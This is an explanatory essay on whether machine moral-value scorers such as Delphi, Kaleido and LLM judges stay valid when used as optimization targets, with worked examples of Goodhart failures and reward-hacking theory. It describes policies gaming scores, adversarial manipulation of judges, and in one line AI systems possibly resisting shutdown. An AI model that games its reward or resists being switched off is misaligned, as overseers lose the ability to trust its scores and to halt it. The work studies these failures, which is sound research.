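# Construct validity of machine moral-value scorers when they become optimization targets

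## What moral-value scorers are and how they become targets

A moral-value scorer is a machine-learning model that scores or labels a text for some moral property, such as whether an act is acceptable or whether a named value counts against it. Researchers built many of these models to study how much of everyday morality a computer can predict. Developers can also use the outputs to train, select or steer another AI system. The scorer's validity then matters more, because a system that learns from a score shifts toward whatever raises it, whether or not the moral property also increases.

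*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduces Kaleido, a scorer that takes a situation and a value and returns two results. Relevance is whether the value bears on the situation, and valence is whether it supports the act, opposes it, or could go either way. For the situation "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", Kaleido labels honesty as relevant and opposing the lie, the friend's well-being as supporting it, and economic well-being as irrelevant.

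Each label has an underlying probability. In one output shown in the model's code repository, also titled *Value Kaleidoscope*, the value "convenience" has a relevance of 0.98 to biking to work instead of driving. Its valence probabilities are 0.03 for supports, 0.75 for opposes and 0.22 for either.

### Three families of scorer

The oldest and simplest design is a classifier trained on moral labels. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) released ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples covering justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. A model trained on it reads a short scenario and, in most tasks, answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether an excuse for not walking the dog is reasonable or whether "dishonest" describes someone who knowingly leaves with too much change. In the well-being task, the model instead returns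 a number for how pleasant a scenario is. It learns from pairs of scenarios to give the higher number to the one people ranked as more pleasant.

Crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks) in the United States, Canada and Great Britain wrote most of the scenarios in ETHICS. Other workers relabeled them, and the team discarded those on which the workers disagreed. This makes the labels clean, but it also means that a model trained on ETHICS is trained almost entirely on easy cases.

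Delphi, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, belongs to the same family but is much larger. It takes a described action and returns one of three classes (positive, discretionary or negative) along with a short phrase such as "it's rude". It rates killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Its labels are 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) attributes these mainly to educated, white crowdworkers in the US.

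Kaleido represents a second family, which scores named considerations one at a time and leaves the overall verdict open. Its makers sort the considerations into three kinds:

- A value is a good or ideal that people cherish for its own sake, such as happiness, justice or freedom.
- A duty is an obligation that someone owes to other people or to society. It gives a reason to act whether or not the person wants to, and breaking it can justify blame.
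- A right is a claim that a person holds against others or against society. It may be a claim to receive something, such as education, or a claim to be left unharmed.

In the case of the lie, honesty is a value, telling the truth is a duty, and the friend might have a right to truthful information.

Kaleido's labels came from GPT-4, a large language model (LLM) from OpenAI. Sorensen and colleagues gave GPT-4 31,000 situations and had it list the values, rights and duties that applied to each, with a valence for every item. Kaleido, a smaller model, then learned to reproduce the resulting 218,000 items. For relevance, the positive examples were items GPT-4 had listed for a situation, and the negative examples were items it had listed for some other situation. The *Model Card for Kaleido* warns against reading relevance as importance, and says the score is closer to the chance that GPT-4 would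 have produced this value for this situation. If so, honesty could score near 1 for both a white lie and perjury.

The separate scores can also collapse into one. Sorensen and colleagues multiply each item's relevance by its valence and add up the products:

V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a)

where a is the action and v runs over the values, rights and duties that Kaleido generates for it. The sum has the convenience that anyone can see which items drove it, or give an item a weight of zero. It is also a single number per action, which is what an optimizer needs. Other scorers in this family, among them ValueLlama and FULCRA, work from a fixed list of ten basic values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed.

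Scorers in the third family grade answers. A reward model is a learned scorer whose output serves as the reward for training another model. It typically learns from people's choices between pairs of responses, then takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade, often against a written rubric. The instructions can be very short. The judge in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) receives one criterion, one response and the question "Does the reasoning response meet the rubric criterion?", and must answer yes or no.

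Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, show how a list of such replies becomes a reward. They use MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which experts wrote weighted criteria describing good features of an answer and faults. The reward is the weighted share of good features present minus the weighted share of faults present, so it runs from −1 to 1. For example, if an answer shows the first two of three good features weighted 3, 2 and 1, and one of two faults weighted 2 each, the reward is 5/6 − 1/2, or 1/3.

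Calling GPT-5 for every verdict during training would have cost too much, so Zhang and colleagues trained a much smaller judge to imitate GPT-5's verdicts. The training score is therefore two steps removed from the experts, who wrote the criteria but did not grade the answers. The criteria may also be biased. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns that rubrics can fix cultural, political or institutional biases in place, and that users may then take them for objective standards.

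These families are less independent than they look. Delphi's training data includes the short commonsense scenarios from ETHICS, and Kaleido's situations come from questions that the public typed into Delphi's online demo. When two of these scorers agree, their related data may be one reason.

### What it takes for a score to be valid

Psychologists faced the same difficulty with tests of intelligence and personality, and their terms apply here. A construct is a property that a score is supposed to measure but that nobody can observe directly. Honesty is a construct because an observer can count someone's false statements, or see whether they return extra change, but can only infer how honest they are. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of its construct.

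Whether a moral scorer is valid depends on what its makers intend it to measure, which is often disputed. Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a predictor of the moral judgments that their US participants would make. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique, replies that by predicting these judgments, Delphi gives users a prescriptive verdict on whatever they typed. Both descriptions can be accepted, but they call for different evidence. A survey of the relevant people could settle whether Delphi predicts their disapproval, but not whether the act is wrong, so a score might be a valid measure of disapproval and a poor measure of wrongness.

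A scorer must be reliable, meaning consistent, before it can be valid. The lie to the friend should get about the same score on a second run, or after someone rewords it as "fibbing to spare a friend's feelings". If the score varies widely, it cannot be measuring anything well. But consistency isn't enough, since a scorer that gave low marks to every long sentence would be perfectly reliable without measuring moral value.

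A test has content validity if its items and labels cover the construct and nothing else. A test of honesty containing only lies between friends would leave out misleading silence and faked data. The well-being task in ETHICS has a similar gap. Hendrycks and colleagues introduce utilitarianism as the view that everyone's well-being should be as high as possible, but their workers ranked scenarios by how pleasant they were for the one person in them. A model can do very well at that task without weighing one person's gain against another's loss, which is most of what utilitarians argue about.

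Convergent validity means that different measures of the same construct agree, so two honesty scorers should rank the same set of answers in roughly the same order. Discriminant validity means that measures of different constructs agree less than measures of the same construct do. A kind lie is polite but dishonest, so an honesty scorer and a politeness scorer should rate it differently. If the two scores always move together, at least one scorer isn't measuring what it is named for. Kaleido's categories sometimes overlap. In the sample outputs that Sorensen and colleagues print for high-fiving someone because their dog has died, "compassion" appears as both a value and a duty, with nearly the same explanation.

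Agreement between scorers can also be a method effect, produced by a shared format or judge rather than by the construct. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, ran five scoring setups on the same model-written answers and measured the rank correlation of four of them with the fifth, where 1 means identical ordering and 0 means no relation. Two setups used the same type of classifier as the reference, a small language model called DeBERTa, and their correlations were 0.98 and 0.84. The other two used different models, and their correlations were 0.46 and 0.31. The comparison is not clean, because the two setups with lower correlations also recorded whether an answer supported or opposed a value, while the DeBERTa setups recorded only whether the value was present. Still, a reader who saw only the first two figures would be far too confident in the scores.

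Measurement invariance requires that people or systems with the same level of the construct get the same distribution of scores, regardless of group or language. Equally honest answers in Hindi and English, for example, should get similar honesty scores. Jiang and colleagues ran a related test on Delphi. They put 213 social and demographic identities into 38 sentences of the form "these people have the right to own property" and counted how often Delphi disagreed, assuming that every group holds every right. Delphi rarely disagreed, but did so most often about people described as poor, homeless or otherwise of low social status.

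### Four routes from score to target

A score becomes an optimization target when someone trains, steers or selects a system to raise it. The most thorough way to do this is reinforcement learning. The policy, meaning the model in training, writes several answers to the same prompt, and the scorer grades each one. An update then makes the answers that beat the group's average more probable and the others less so, and the cycle repeats over many prompts. Zhang and colleagues write the general objective as

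maximize E[r(x, y)] − λ D(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, π is the policy, and π_ref is the model it started from. D measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of π_ref. D is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and increases as they differ more. The weight λ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement, so with a small λ the policy can move far from π_ref for a slightly higher score.

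*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the policy model itself as the judge. The judge is given a context, a set of ethical criteria and an answer, and the reward depends on how much more probable "yes" is than "no" as its next word. The reward is +2.5 for a confident yes, −1.0 for a detected violation and −0.5 for anything in between. For mathematics problems, a program checks the answer against the known solution, and a correct answer also receives +2.5, so the model's own confident "yes" about ethics is rewarded as much as an answer verified as correct. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) likewise let a policy compare its own moral arguments in pairs and turn the preferences into its reward.

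Best-of-n selection needs no training. A model produces n candidates, a scorer ranks them, and the user sees only the top one. Jiang and colleagues did something close to this with Delphi, using it to re-rank a story generator's candidate sentences so that the most morally positive ones went into the story. This changed the stories without changing the generator's parameters. The selection pressure grows with n. The top-scoring of four candidates is usually an ordinary answer, but the top-scoring of ten thousand has an extreme score, possibly because the scorer misjudged it.

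In run-time steering, the scorer's output makes a system more or less likely to choose each available action at every step. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested in 2020 that models with ethical knowledge might steer a chatbot's text or help an agent choose good actions over bad ones. Other researchers have since used Delphi to guide agents away from harmful actions in text-based games.

Filtering uses the scorer earlier, to grade a pool of possible training texts. The developer drops those below some threshold, and a new model learns from the rest. Kaleido's dataset shows how much a filter can remove, although its filter tested for topic and quality, not moral merit. Sorensen and colleagues started with 1.3 million user queries, used a classifier to remove those that were not actions or were unrelated to morality, among other problems, and kept 31,000. If a moral scorer did the filtering, any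 kind of text it wrongly scored low would be missing from the next model's training data, and nobody would see a bad output that revealed the mistake.

All four routes take a scorer away from the conditions in which people tested it. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of LLMs and found that most ask whether a model matches human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios. People test scorers in much the same way. Delphi matched crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of held-out items, but those items came from the same datasets as its training examples, and nobody had written them to score well with Delphi. Training a policy against a scorer, by contrast, reinforces text because it scored well, and the policy may find wordings that no crowdworker would have thought to submit. It is an open question whether a score that measures honesty, a right or a duty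 tolerably well on ordinary text still does so on text produced by optimizing for that score.

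## Why a valid score can fail once it is optimized

A moral-value scorer can do well on every standard test of validity and still fail when it is optimized. How serious this problem is depends partly on what validity means. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of validity that psychologists developed for human tests, and these accounts have different consequences for someone who wants to optimize a score.

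### Three accounts of validity

The oldest account of construct validity comes from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who argued in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, a web of lawlike relations linking it to other constructs and to things people can observe. A score is valid if it correlates with other measures in the way the network predicts. An honesty score, for example, should fall as false statements become more common, rise somewhat with a fairness score, and correlate little with politeness. Freiesleben favors this account for language models. It doesn't require anything called "reasoning" or "morality" to exist inside the model, and many relations are easy to check because a model can take far more tests than a human volunteer.

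The relations in the network hold for a particular population of texts, though. A developer who selects or trains on the score changes that population, and the correlations may not carry over. On this account, the developer has to measure them again on the optimized outputs.

Samuel Messick (in 1989) and later Michael Kane treated validity as a property of how scores are interpreted and used, rather than of the test itself. Validity in this sense consists of the evidence and assumptions that support a particular interpretation and use. Evidence that a score predicts which acts US crowdworkers will disapprove of therefore does little to show that training a chatbot to raise the score will make it behave better. Freiesleben objects that this account makes validity very broad, since it mixes measurement with the ethics of test use, and that it says little about what the construct is. The objection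 is fair for someone designing an honesty test from scratch, but the breadth is useful when a score is optimized, because under this account a new use requires a new argument.

Denny Borsboom's 2004 account of validity is the strictest. It requires that the construct exist and that differences in it cause the differences in the score. Freiesleben thinks this is too strict for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess morality rather than merely behave as if it did. The requirement is easier to meet for scorers that grade texts, since a text either contains a false statement or it doesn't. But it is harder to meet for Kaleido, which learned its relevance scores from GPT-4's lists. GPT-4's tendencies directly cause the score, and honesty affects it only as far as those tendencies respond to honesty.

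A score that passes Borsboom's test can still be a bad target. Room temperature causes a thermometer's reading, but a lighter held under the bulb can also raise the reading while barely warming the room. A target must meet a stronger condition than any in the three accounts. Raising the score *by the means available to the optimizer* must also raise the construct.

### Selecting the best of n

The simplest case to work out is best-of-n selection. Suppose that across a model's ordinary answers the true value U and the score S jointly follow a normal distribution, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is r. Then U splits into a part that follows the score and a part that doesn't:

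U = rS + √(1 − r²) Z

where Z is standard normal noise, independent of S. Picking an answer by its score does nothing to Z, which stays at zero on average. The expected true value of the winner is therefore

E[U] = r × E[highest of n standard normals]

With 16 candidates, the highest score is expected to be 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If scores correlate with true value at r = 0.3, choosing the top-scoring candidate has an expected gain of 0.3 × 1.77, or about 0.53 standard deviations of true value.

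The cost in KL divergence, the usual measure of optimization pressure, also has a simple form. Let u be an answer's score quantile, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Best-of-n selection multiplies the probability density of that answer by nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners:

KL = log n + (n − 1) × E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

because E[log u] is −1/n for the highest of n draws. For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats (a nat is the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms).

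Adding candidates always increases the gain, but by less each time. The gain is 0.75 with a hundred candidates and about 1.2 with ten thousand. If real scorers worked this way, a scorer with a correlation of 0.3 would be a weak but harmless target, and a developer could learn nearly everything they needed from a study that reported the correlation.

### A flaw in one percent of the answers

Now suppose that 1% of the answers have a moralizing tone, which adds 4 to the score. These answers are unsolicited lectures, and their mean true value is −1. U and S still correlate at 0.3 within each group, moralizing or ordinary.

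Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe any reward as a lossy compression of what people want. They use the term "survivor features" for surface traits, such as wordiness and deferential formatting, that still raise the score after the compression has discarded much of what made them a sign of quality.

The flaw barely shows in the overall correlation:

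- The covariance of U and S falls from 0.30 to 0.30 − (0.01 × 0.99 × 4 × 1) = 0.260.
- The variance of S rises to 1 + (0.01 × 0.99 × 4²) = 1.158.
- The variance of U rises to 1 + (0.01 × 0.99 × 1²) = 1.010.
- The correlation is now 0.260 / √(1.158 × 1.010), or about 0.24.

A validation study with a thousand answers would estimate that correlation with a standard error of about 0.03. It would have no flawless version of the scorer for comparison, so a value of 0.24 would not look suspicious.

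When the highest-scoring of ten candidates is selected, there is a 90.4% chance that none of the ten moralizes, in which case the winner's expected true value is 0.46. In the other 9.6% of cases, a moralizing answer nearly always wins, and the winner's expected true value is −0.96. The overall expected value is 0.904 × 0.46 − 0.096 × 0.96, or about +0.33.

With 300 candidates, there are three moralizing answers on average, and one of them wins 92% of the time. When one does, its true value averages about −0.75, a little better than −1 because it is usually the best-scoring of several. When an ordinary answer wins, its true value averages +0.90. The winner's mean true value is therefore 0.92 × (−0.75) + 0.08 × 0.90, or about −0.62.

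| Candidates (n) | KL cost (nats) | Expected true value, no flaw | Expected true value, 1% flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 2.43 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.75 | −0.23 |
| 300 | 4.71 | 0.86 | −0.62 |

The benefit peaks at around 11 candidates and falls to zero by about 60. The exact figures assume that the score still carries some information among moralizing answers. If it carried none, the value at n = 300 would be about −0.85. Under the original assumption, the curve turns up again after several hundred candidates, because selection is then among moralizing answers of differing quality, but it takes more than 100,000 candidates to get back to zero.

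### What training does to the spurious part

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty behaves similarly. The policy that maximizes the average score minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting model π_ref is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(S(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is here a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Statisticians call this exponential tilting: each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. A smaller λ means harder optimization.

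Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, splits the score into a true part U and a spurious part W, which people's ratings happened to reward but which has no real tie to quality:

S = αU + (1 − α)W

The tilting factor then also splits into exp(αU/λ) × exp((1 − α)W/λ). Suppose α = 0.6 and two answers have equal true value U, but their spurious parts W differ by 1. At λ = 1, training multiplies the odds in favor of the answer with the larger spurious part by 1.5. At λ = 0.1 it multiplies them by 55, and at λ = 0.05 by nearly 3,000.

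This does not have to lower true value. Among answers of true value u, the spurious part contributes an average factor

m(u) = E[exp((1 − α)W/λ) | U = u]

If W has the same distribution at every level of true value, m(u) is a constant and cancels out. The policy then shifts partly toward irrelevant features, but its answers still get better. Optimization does damage when high values of W are concentrated among poor answers, and a few extreme cases are enough because the factor is exponential.

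Gans gives an example with three possible answers. Two are common, each with probability 0.49. Their acceptabilities (his measure of true value) are 0.9 and 0.6, and their rewards are 0.62 and 0.48. The third is rare, with probability 0.02 and acceptability 0.4, but a high spurious score raises its reward to 0.64, the highest of the three. Under the starting model, mean acceptability is 0.743 and reward correlates with acceptability at 0.88, which would count as excellent in a validation study. As λ goes to zero, the policy converges to giving only the third answer, and mean acceptability drops to 0.4.

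Mean acceptability at first improves, rising to 0.86 at λ = 0.05. It is still 0.78 at λ = 0.01 but drops to 0.55 at λ = 0.005. A developer who checked progress at λ = 0.05 would have good reason to continue.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, covers several mechanisms. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four of them, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes.

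In the **regressional** variant, the score is the goal plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for noise that raised them. In the flawless normal case above, the winner of 16 scores 1.77 but is worth only 0.53. This causes disappointment rather than harm, and a developer who knows r can correct for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says this variant appears to be the easiest to beat.

In the **extremal** variant, optimization moves outputs into a region where the relation between score and goal no longer holds. This shift can be sharp, which makes it harder to anticipate. The moralizing answers are an example because they are too rare to matter in an ordinary sample but dominate the top scores. *Embedded Agency* compares the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation.

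In a **causal** failure, the score and the goal correlate because of something else, so raising the score does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model may learn to reward length itself, and optimization then produces longer answers that are no better. A moral scorer might similarly reward mentions of other people's feelings, which are common in considerate advice but easy to add to inconsiderate advice.

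In the **adversarial** case, an agent deliberately games the score. In 2022, Gao and colleagues did not expect this in their experiments because their models were too weak for it, but they warned that their results might stop holding once models became capable of it. Wang and colleagues now treat manipulating judges as an established kind of reward hacking.

The variants require different evidence. A correlation study can estimate the size of the regressional variant, but it provides almost no evidence about the extremal variant unless the sample includes high-scoring outputs from an optimized policy. Detecting the causal variant requires an experiment that changes a feature while holding the rest of the text fixed.

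### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers use the KL penalty largely to protect against errors in the reward, on the theory that the scorer is accurate for a policy that stays close to its starting point. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this protection can fail completely.

Write the score as S = U + X, where X is the scorer's error. The result depends on how fast large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t, and light-tailed otherwise. Suppose a policy behaves exactly like the starting model, except that with a small probability c/t it gives an answer whose score is above t. These answers add at least about c to the average score, however large t is. The KL cost is roughly

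(c/t) × log(1/P(S > t))

where P(S > t) is the chance that the starting model produces such an answer. If that chance falls exponentially, the logarithm grows in step with t and the cost settles near a constant. If the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than t and the cost goes to zero.

For example, let P(S > t) be 1/t³ and let c = 1. With t = 1,000, the policy raises its average score by 1.5 with a KL divergence of about 0.013 nats from the starting model. With t = 1,000,000, the same increase requires less than 0.00003 nats. A policy like this can reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying almost identical to the starting model, so the KL penalty stays close to zero. If the true value has a light tail, its average hardly changes.

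*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a similar divide without any KL term. Normally distributed errors produce only a very weak effect, but when the error has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true value without limit. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly did not find them. On text written by a chat model, the rewards from Starling 7B, one of the two, looked roughly normally distributed. They also ran an automated search for token sequences with extreme rewards. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the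 average reward by about 0.02.

Heavy tails are probably a minor worry for moral-value scorers, because many of them return a probability or a number between fixed limits, and a bounded score cannot have a heavy tail in the relevant sense. The assumption of independence is the bigger problem, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems to be false in practice. In their counterexample, the true value U is standard normal, and the scorer is perfectly accurate except when U lies between −1 and 1, where it makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The scorer is unbiased, since its error averages zero at every level of U. But a true value of 10 is a ten-standard-deviation event, while a mediocre answer can get a score of 10 from an error of about five standard deviations. As the score rises, the expected true value therefore approaches 1, the upper edge of the range where the scorer makes errors.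 Kwa and colleagues put the limit at zero, but an answer worth 1 needs a smaller error to reach a given high score than an answer worth 0 does, and that advantage grows with the score.

An unbiased scorer with light-tailed errors can thus still fail to pick out excellent answers at the top of its range. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this general kind of dependence explains why experimenters see overoptimization even in reward models with light tails. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and formally defines different strengths of the effect.

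### Proxies that nobody can hack

Could a developer build a scorer that is imperfect but safe under any amount of optimization? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give this question a precise form. Let J_S(π) be the average score of policy π, and J_U(π) its average true value. The score is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

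J_S(π) < J_S(π′) and J_U(π) > J_U(π′)

so that moving from π to π′ improves the score and makes things worse. It is unhackable if no such pair exists.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" shows that when policies may randomize freely, a score and the true value are unhackable only if one of them is constant or they rank every policy identically. For example, suppose a model can tell a lie, give an evasive answer, or find a kind way to be honest, with true values of 0, 1 and 2. A scorer gives the lie 0 and both of the other answers 1. It never ranks a worse answer above a better one, so it looks safe. But a policy that always evades scores higher than one that is kindly honest 90% of the time and lies 10% of the time, by 1 to 0.9, even though its true value is lower, at 1 compared with 1.8.

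The general proof also uses the fact that averages are linear in the probabilities. Unless two linear functions point in the same direction, every open region of policies contains a pair that they rank in opposite orders. Such pairs exist even among policies that already score well and among policies that are almost deterministic, because Skalse and colleagues show that both sets contain open regions. Language models choose their words at random from a distribution, so this discouraging result applies to them.

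When the list of policies is finite, useful unhackable scores usually exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem on this point by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) must not all lie on one line. Without this condition, the theorem fails when there are only two policies, because any score that distinguishes them either agrees with the true ranking or reverses it. A developer choosing among five finished models may therefore face less risk of hacking than one running reinforcement learning against the same scorer, though the developer still has to find an unhackable score.

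Skalse and colleagues also use a cleaning robot to show how much a score can leave out. Three rooms matter equally, and the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A reward that ignores one room is unhackable, but one that ignores two is hackable because it ranks cleaning the one rewarded room above cleaning both of the others. Roughly, omissions are safe if everything omitted matters no more, in total, than any single thing the reward includes, and few ethical rubrics could meet that standard.

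The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues admit. It counts a score as hackable even if no training run would ever reach the policies in the bad pair, and they stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a more practical definition. It starts with a score that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, and defines hacking as optimization that produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy. By this standard, selection in the one-percent example is not reward hacking at 30 candidates, but it is at 100.

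### What the fragility results prove

In a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, value depends on many features that compete for limited resources, but the proxy includes only some of them. Maximizing the proxy then drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources spent on that feature could go to one the proxy includes.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that this alone doesn't show that the result is worse than doing nothing. In his example, people care equally about happiness and beauty, but the proxy measures only happiness. Starting from 3 units of each, maximizing the proxy leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so the total falls from 6 to 4.25. Starting from 2 units of each, maximizing it raises the total from 4 to 4.25. Neth's condition for harm is that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that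 every attainable world where it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Most moral scorers seem likely to meet this condition. For instance, a world with no privacy at all would probably be worse than ours even if a harm-avoidance score were at its maximum.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that including every feature is not enough either. In their setup, researchers can guarantee that an agent's values pass some test of how close they are to human values, and the agent then optimizes the world with unlimited power. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimizing it, by any method, drives human value to its minimum. They study three versions of the closeness test.

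When the number of possible worlds is finite, the test limits the share of them that the agent may value differently from humans. If humans consider no world perfect, a catastrophic proxy exists whenever the test permits disagreement about even one world. The paper's example is a railway junction with four possible settings. The agent agrees with humans about three of them and gives its highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide. If humans consider some worlds perfect, the agent must disagree about all of those and one more for a catastrophe to occur, so a catastrophe is somewhat easier to rule out.

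When worlds vary continuously, no test of this type is enough. However little disagreement the test permits, a value function can pass it while being close to the human one nearly everywhere but having a very thin spike at the worst possible world.

In the remaining version, the agent cares about all the same attributes as humans and always prefers more of each, but may trade them off differently. Optimization then at least ends at a point where improving one attribute requires reducing another, but some of these points can be terrible. A restaurant agent that values both meals served and customer satisfaction could still serve as many meals as possible while leaving customers completely unsatisfied. Kaleido's summed score raises the same issue, because even a complete list of values, rights and duties doesn't determine how much each should count.

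These are existence proofs under strong assumptions. Cross and colleagues assume an optimizer with no limits, and they say they have not shown that catastrophic proxies are likely. The spike is an unnatural function that ordinary training might never produce, and estimating the odds that it would requires an assumption about which functions training tends to produce. The proofs do establish that no average rate of agreement can by itself rule out a disaster under unlimited optimization. Delphi's rate of agreement with crowdworkers measures how often it errs, but it can't be used to determine whether an optimizer would end up at one of those errors.

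### When mild optimization is safe

Optimization can be limited, and in both of the worked examples above, moderate pressure made the answers better. Gans recommends a larger λ whenever the reward may be wrong, and Cross and colleagues point to quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of what the starting model would produce, instead of taking the top-scoring option.

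When an optimizer draws from the top-scoring fraction q of the starting model's answers, no answer can become more than 1/q times as probable as it was, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the starting model's, whatever scorer is used. In the one-percent example, drawing from the top tenth of answers gives an expected true value of about +0.39, with a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the starting model. Best-of-n selection with 26 candidates has the same KL divergence but gives about +0.25. The same KL divergence can therefore be more or less dangerous depending on how the optimizer selects answers.

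However, the guarantee depends on the quality of the starting model. Moralizing answers make up 1% of the original output and about 10% of the top tenth, which is tolerable. They make up about 85% of the top hundredth, and drawing from that gives −0.63. To choose q safely, the developer needs some idea of how common the bad high-scoring answers are and how much harm each one does, but has neither for an undiscovered flaw.

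Neth considers a different kind of mildness, which he calls chill optimization. It means optimizing the best available proxy, stopping when things get worse, building a better proxy, and repeating. This requires knowing only whether things are improving, not exactly how good they are. Even that is hard to judge. If people could easily see whether a chatbot was becoming more honest, they would have less need for an honesty scorer. The harm may also appear late, or other causes may hide it, and someone has to be able and willing to stop the optimization. Neth notes that institutions sometimes have reasons to keep using a failing metric, and that AI systems might resist being switched off.

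Stopping early also requires counting all the optimization, including any done by other people. Suppose one team uses a scorer to keep the top tenth of a pool of training texts, and a model learns to reproduce that distribution faithfully. Another team then uses the same scorer to select the top tenth of the model's answers. Each step is mild, but together they select the top hundredth, which takes the example from +0.39 to −0.63.

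## Tests of agreement between scorers and human judges

The usual evidence for a moral-value scorer is that people agree with it. Researchers either show raters scored texts and count how often the raters accept the scores, or collect the raters' own scores and correlate the two sets. Kaleido is a good case to study because Sorensen and colleagues ran many checks of both kinds and published the unfavorable results as well as the favorable ones.

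### What Kaleido learned from GPT-4

Kaleido was trained on ValuePrism, a dataset of about 98,000 values, 49,000 rights and 72,000 duties, or roughly seven items per situation. The situations came from Delphi's demo, so the largest cluster consists of 732 variations on stealing bread to relieve hunger. GPT-4 also wrote a short explanation for each item, and the whole dataset cost $1,044 to generate. Paying people to check a tenth of it cost $4,680, which partly explains why scorers learn from other models.

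The irrelevant items in Kaleido's relevance training were ones that GPT-4 had listed for other situations. For "making dinner that I like but nobody else does", one such item is punctuality, although no one had judged it to be irrelevant.

This setup determines what a perfectly trained model would return. Let a be the probability that GPT-4 lists an item for the situation at hand, and b the share of all situations for which it lists that item. The dataset has equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant pairs. For a situation with an average number of items, the pair therefore appears as relevant at a rate of a and as irrelevant at a rate of about b. The best possible score is

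R = a / (a + b)

Suppose, hypothetically, that GPT-4 lists respect for 60% of situations like this one and 30% of situations overall. Respect then scores 0.67. An obscure right that GPT-4 lists for 20% of similar situations and 1% overall scores 0.95, even though GPT-4 lists it a third as often as respect in similar situations. Neither rate measures what people consider relevant.

### How people rated the items

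Three crowdworkers reviewed each item for about 3,000 of the situations. All three agreed that the item was good in 91% of cases and that its valence was correct in 87%. The standard was lenient because raters were told to approve an item if someone else could find it reasonable, even if they disagreed with it themselves.

Of the individual ratings, 97% were "good", and all three raters chose "good" for 91% of the items. If each rater had answered "good" at random 97% of the time, without reading anything, all three would still have chosen it for 91% of the items (0.97³). Fleiss' kappa was 0.04, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, given how often raters use each answer. Sorensen and colleagues reply that kappa is known to be low when nearly all the answers are the same. That is true, but the ratings still don't show whether GPT-4's items are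 almost uniformly good, with the few complaints being noise, or whether the raters approved of anything that sounded plausible. Including some deliberately bad items would help distinguish these explanations.

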